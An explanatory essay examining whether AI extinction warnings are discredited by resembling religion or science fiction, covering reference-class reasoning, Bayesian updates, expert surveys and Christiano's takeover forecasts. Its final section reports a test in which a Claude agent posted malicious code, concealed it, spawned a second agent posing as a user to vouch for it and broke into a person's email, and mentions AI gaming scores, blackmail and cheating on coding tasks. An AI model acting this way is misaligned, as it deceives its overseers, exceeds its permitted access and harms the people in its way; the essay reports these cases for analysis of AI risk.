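AI companies now use AI to do AI research, so Chollet's argument can be compared with a real case. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's model, Claude, produced more code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project. Even if AI did all of it instantly, the other 60% would remain, and the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

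Anthropic's actual speed-up is about that size. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This is roughly what Chollet would have predicted, but a single measurement can't show whether the speed-up will grow. Companies can use AI on the bottleneck itself, and if AI learned to review code reliably, some other step would become the slowest.

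The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because the company has seen no flattening so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since growth that later levels off can look exponential at first.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability would approach infinity by a particular date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested. But it also describes growth that is faster than exponential and has no such date. The outcome depends heavily on how long each round of AI improving AI takes, and a bottleneck such as human review makes each round longer. Chollet was right that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion, but neither the mathematics nor Anthropic's experience shows that one is impossible.

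Even if Chollet's essay were right throughout, it would remove only one route to disaster, because AI doom doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Critics compare AI doom to films as well as to religion. In the 2017 essay, Chollet cited *Transcendence*, a 2014 film, as an example of the belief that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural powers. Yudkowsky sympathised up to a point. He wrote that when he tells a taxi driver he works on AI, half the time the driver says, "Oh, like Skynet!" But he thought that anyone who wants to know whether an intelligence explosion is likely has to consider the best arguments, even if others are more popular. Similarly, it makes no difference to physics if Deepak Chopra, who writes about spirituality and quantum mechanics, has more readers than any physicist.

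Sounding like science fiction doesn't prove an idea false, any more than resembling a myth does. People wrote stories about travelling to the Moon long before anyone went there. The people building AI sometimes concede the resemblance to science fiction. The blog post *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that superintelligence "sounds like science fiction right now", and that his company has been in that position before. That precedent isn't much of an argument for superintelligence either, since many ideas that used to sound like science fiction still sound that way today.

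The objection is more useful against particular details. A film needs a villain and a fight that the heroes might win, so someone who got their idea of AI from *The Terminator* has good reason to doubt that machines would hate people or send armed robots after them. The usual argument for AI doom relies on instrumental convergence and doesn't require hatred or armed robots.

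## Can the resemblance still count as evidence?

A resemblance can't show that AI doom is false, but it might show that it's unlikely. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. It seems sensible to give the next such prediction a low probability before hearing the details, just as an insurer sets prices for new drivers by how often other new drivers crash. The past cases used to make such an estimate are called its reference class. This argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because the track record of similar predictions bears on whether a new one is true.

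### A record of failure

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, put this argument to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years or perhaps in 200. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't, they will die or suffer something worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment have the same form, and gives them almost no weight because all earlier claims of that form were wrong. Surveys of experts in or near the community wouldn't change Briggs's mind much, since trusting the equivalent experts in the past would have been a mistake.

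A student of philosophy and religious studies made a related case on the same forum, comparing evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. The student thought that anyone who predicts the end of the world should explain how their prediction differs from the failed ones and why that makes it more credible. Climate scientists can do this. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate, according to one assessment. The student argued that AI researchers mostly have a history of broken promises. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, for example, ended "with a whimper" in 1992 after the country had put $850 million into it.

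But those researchers were wrong because they expected too much of AI too soon. Commenters replied that forecasters had more recently expected too little, as they did before a Google program beat a champion at Go in 2016, and the student conceded that this made the risk somewhat more credible. Four years of further progress have weakened this part of the essay considerably. Still, nobody has a track record of predicting what AI will do to people, which is a different question from what AI can do.

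Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* uses secular predictions instead. It dates the first popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation to just after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared global radioactive fallout, mass starvation in the 1970s, the exhaustion of metals and fuel, and nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor writes that people give each apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive, then lose interest even though no one has refuted it. The usual mistake is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

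Fisher and Severini describe an even closer parallel to the singularity in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

These are better comparisons for AI doom than religious prophecies, because the people who made them also reasoned about technology. They also do less to discredit it, since Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right to expect that bombers would devastate cities. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918 and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

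### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks a warning about AI has a 10% chance of being true, then notices that the warning resembles apocalyptic religion. How much the resemblance should change their estimate depends on how often true warnings resemble apocalyptic religion and how often false ones do.

Say that 60% of true warnings and 90% of false ones take that form. The resemblance is then two-thirds as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new ones:

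1/9 × 2/3 = 2/27, or a probability of about 7%.

If the rates are 5% and 50%, the Bayes factor is 1/10. The odds fall to 1:90, a probability of about 1%.

All of these figures are invented. The arithmetic isn't in dispute, but the rates are, and different rates can give almost any answer. Some rates are easier to defend than others, though. A true warning of human extinction has to say that everyone will die, so the catastrophe in the doomers' story can hardly count against it. But a true warning doesn't have to promise paradise to those who heed it. If such promises are much more common in false warnings than in true ones, the resemblance should lower the probability of a warning more when it includes one.

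People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who put the probability of AI doom at 10% because most predictions of doom have failed has already taken those failures into account, and shouldn't lower the figure again just because AI doom is a similar prediction.

Strong evidence can raise a low starting probability. If the evidence is 20 times more likely when the warning is true than when it is false, odds of 1 to 90 become 20 to 90, or about 18%. Whether the arguments for AI doom are that strong depends partly on how well people can check them.

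If only 1% of a source's arguments are sound, and a reviewer accepts 99% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones, then an argument the reviewer accepts has a 50% chance of being sound. A worse reviewer, who accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, raises the chance from 1% to only about 1.5%, so the source is still the best guide. A mathematician with a proof-checking program is like the first reviewer and has little reason to care whether a theorem's author is a crank, but someone judging what a superintelligence would want is more like the second. Other steps in the case for AI doom, such as the claim that AI systems deceive people to reach a goal, are easier to test.

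### No survivors, and other problems with the record

No one would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", calls this survivorship bias. Survivors would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed whether humanity had been safe or repeatedly lucky, so the failures are a poor guide to how dangerous the world is.

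But they do show how readily people make false predictions. Many of the failed predictions on Landau-Taylor's list were of collapse or mass starvation, which plenty of people would have survived to confirm. There would also be survivors to confirm an AI takeover that left people alive.

The choice of reference class is a bigger problem. One of Briggs's commenters suggested a physicist in 1942 who warns that atomic weapons are coming, and a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province because of a new disease. The commenter also imagined an Aztec ruler in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed and ignores the news because the priests' prophecies have always been wrong. But the commenter chose these examples knowing how they turned out. Briggs preferred a class of claims that a godlike creature is coming, and that people will enjoy heaven on earth or perish depending on what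 they do first, but that class leaves out doomers who expect no heaven.

The same commenter asked how many independent messianic claims there have been. If most derive from Christianity, a hundred failed prophecies may be closer to one repeated mistake than to a hundred separate ones.

Will Petillo, who contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, counted only warnings that many relevant experts supported. Petillo judged that fears of overpopulation were false, but that the dangers from the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war were real and people had averted or reduced them. Petillo admitted to working from memory and without much rigour. Landau-Taylor, by contrast, counts nuclear war and climate change among the failed apocalypses. When people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, it takes a separate investigation to find out whether the warning was false or people prevented the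 disaster.

### Distrusting a persuasive argument

Some people distrust a persuasive argument for AI doom even when they can't find anything wrong with it, because they have heard too many convincing arguments for false conclusions. Effective altruists call this epistemic learned helplessness. A commenter who had chosen to work on AI safety told Briggs that the attitude is often wise, but that in its extreme form it would mean dividing one's belief among the world's religions in proportion to their number of followers.

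The commenter trusted the case for AI risk because the people who make it argue with each other, invite criticism and have thought about the problem for a long time. That description may be accurate, but members of many mistaken movements would say the same about themselves. A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence of good judgement than the members' own opinion of their debates.

One critic of Maciej Cegłowski's talk, which compared superintelligence with God, similarly thought he had attacked the people who hold the idea instead of their reasoning. The critic pointed out that physicists at Los Alamos responded to the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere by calculating whether it could, rather than mocking the idea.

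That was the right response to an outlandish fear. But the physicists already had the equations they needed, whereas nobody has equations for how a superintelligence would behave. Distrust is therefore more reasonable here than it would have been at Los Alamos. It justifies uncertainty about whether AI is safe, not confidence that it is, and it applies equally to persuasive arguments for safety.

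### Do doomers behave like believers?

If doomers held their view as an article of faith, one would expect them to keep it whatever happened and explain away any failure. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, is a partial counterexample. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He changed his mind about the timing but became more alarmed, so a doomer who became less worried after good news would be stronger evidence against the charge.

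*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's essay, warns that if AI progress stalls, believers could claim it was on course until safety campaigners held it back. This would be a convenient excuse, but it might also be true. To check, an outsider would need to see what the companies had actually delayed.

Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists more to mood than to technical disagreement, and traced his own worry to being "mildly depressed". This gives some support to Chollet's psychological explanation. But if Hinton is right, the optimists' confidence would also come from their mood, so they are in no better position.

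### What researchers and forecasters expect

The fear of extinction extends beyond a small group of believers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because some people gave very large figures. A researcher who says 5% thinks catastrophe is unlikely but doesn't dismiss it as a fantasy.

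Briggs's objection about deferring to believers is weaker here because the survey chose people for their publications, not their opinions. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so only around 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took the doomers' perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who responded, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of such surveys can change the answers substantially.

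Selection can affect the answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. But the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two or more years between the surveys.

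The Grace survey is now three years old. AI Impacts, which runs it, repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* described those results only as "coming soon". Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold this opinion about policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

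The best recent forecasts concern a smaller disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improved:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
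|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' worry therefore depends on what AI can do, as it should if they are responding to the technology. Believers in a fixed prophecy would have less reason to change their figures. But these numbers are not probabilities of extinction, which is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

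The threshold for catastrophe matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but the study counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic.

Medians also hide enormous disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Answers that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand show that thoughtful people can examine the question and find the danger negligible or alarming, but their median doesn't measure the risk.

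### The complaint that nothing could refute it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to theology than science. They say the book offers untestable theories about immensely powerful beings, supports them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and ends in a choice between salvation and extinction. They contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which they say is wrong but at least starts from observations. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, so they have an interest in the matter, but it would be a genetic fallacy to dismiss their argument for that reason.

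Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI strange preferences nobody intended, and that an AI may act friendly without being friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might also be feigning friendliness, and the cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They also think Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of AI misbehaviour, which include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitism, are evidence of human rather than alien drives, because people do all of these things.

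The last point doesn't make AI much safer, since a superintelligence with the drives of a selfish or cruel person could be a disaster. One reader defended the book better by arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. That could well be true, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Barnett and colleagues reasonably ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, without demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

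Christiano's warnings of November 2026 partly answer it. Training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and he argues that AI is learning to game the scoring. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) recounts Christiano's main example, a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a person stood in the way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the person's email.

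This is the kind of specific evidence that the cookie example lacked. Barnett and colleagues could accept it without becoming doomers. They already consider gaming the score one of the most plausible risks from AI, but they think engineers will have time to find and fix such problems as AI gradually becomes more powerful. Christiano doubts there will be enough time.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military. He considers this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. Wells's subtitle says that AI will "probably kill most of us", but Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened. Landau-Taylor complains that experts'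 caveats disappear as their warnings spread, and Christiano's caveat was lost within three days.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also reports Christiano's forecasts that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, says Christiano was partly reacting to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

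Events can count against these forecasts, though some more than others. A year without a takeover would hardly distinguish someone who had put the risk at 10% from someone who had put it at 1%, since both thought a takeover unlikely. Three years without one, with AI development continuing at full speed, would be more informative. That outcome would be about twice as likely if the risk had been 1% as if it had been 50%, so it would roughly halve the odds that Christiano was right. The forecast about superintelligence can be checked sooner, by November 2027. But both forecasts assume that AI development doesn't slow down. Christiano hopes governments will slow it, and if they do, no one will find out whether he was right about what would have happened otherwise.
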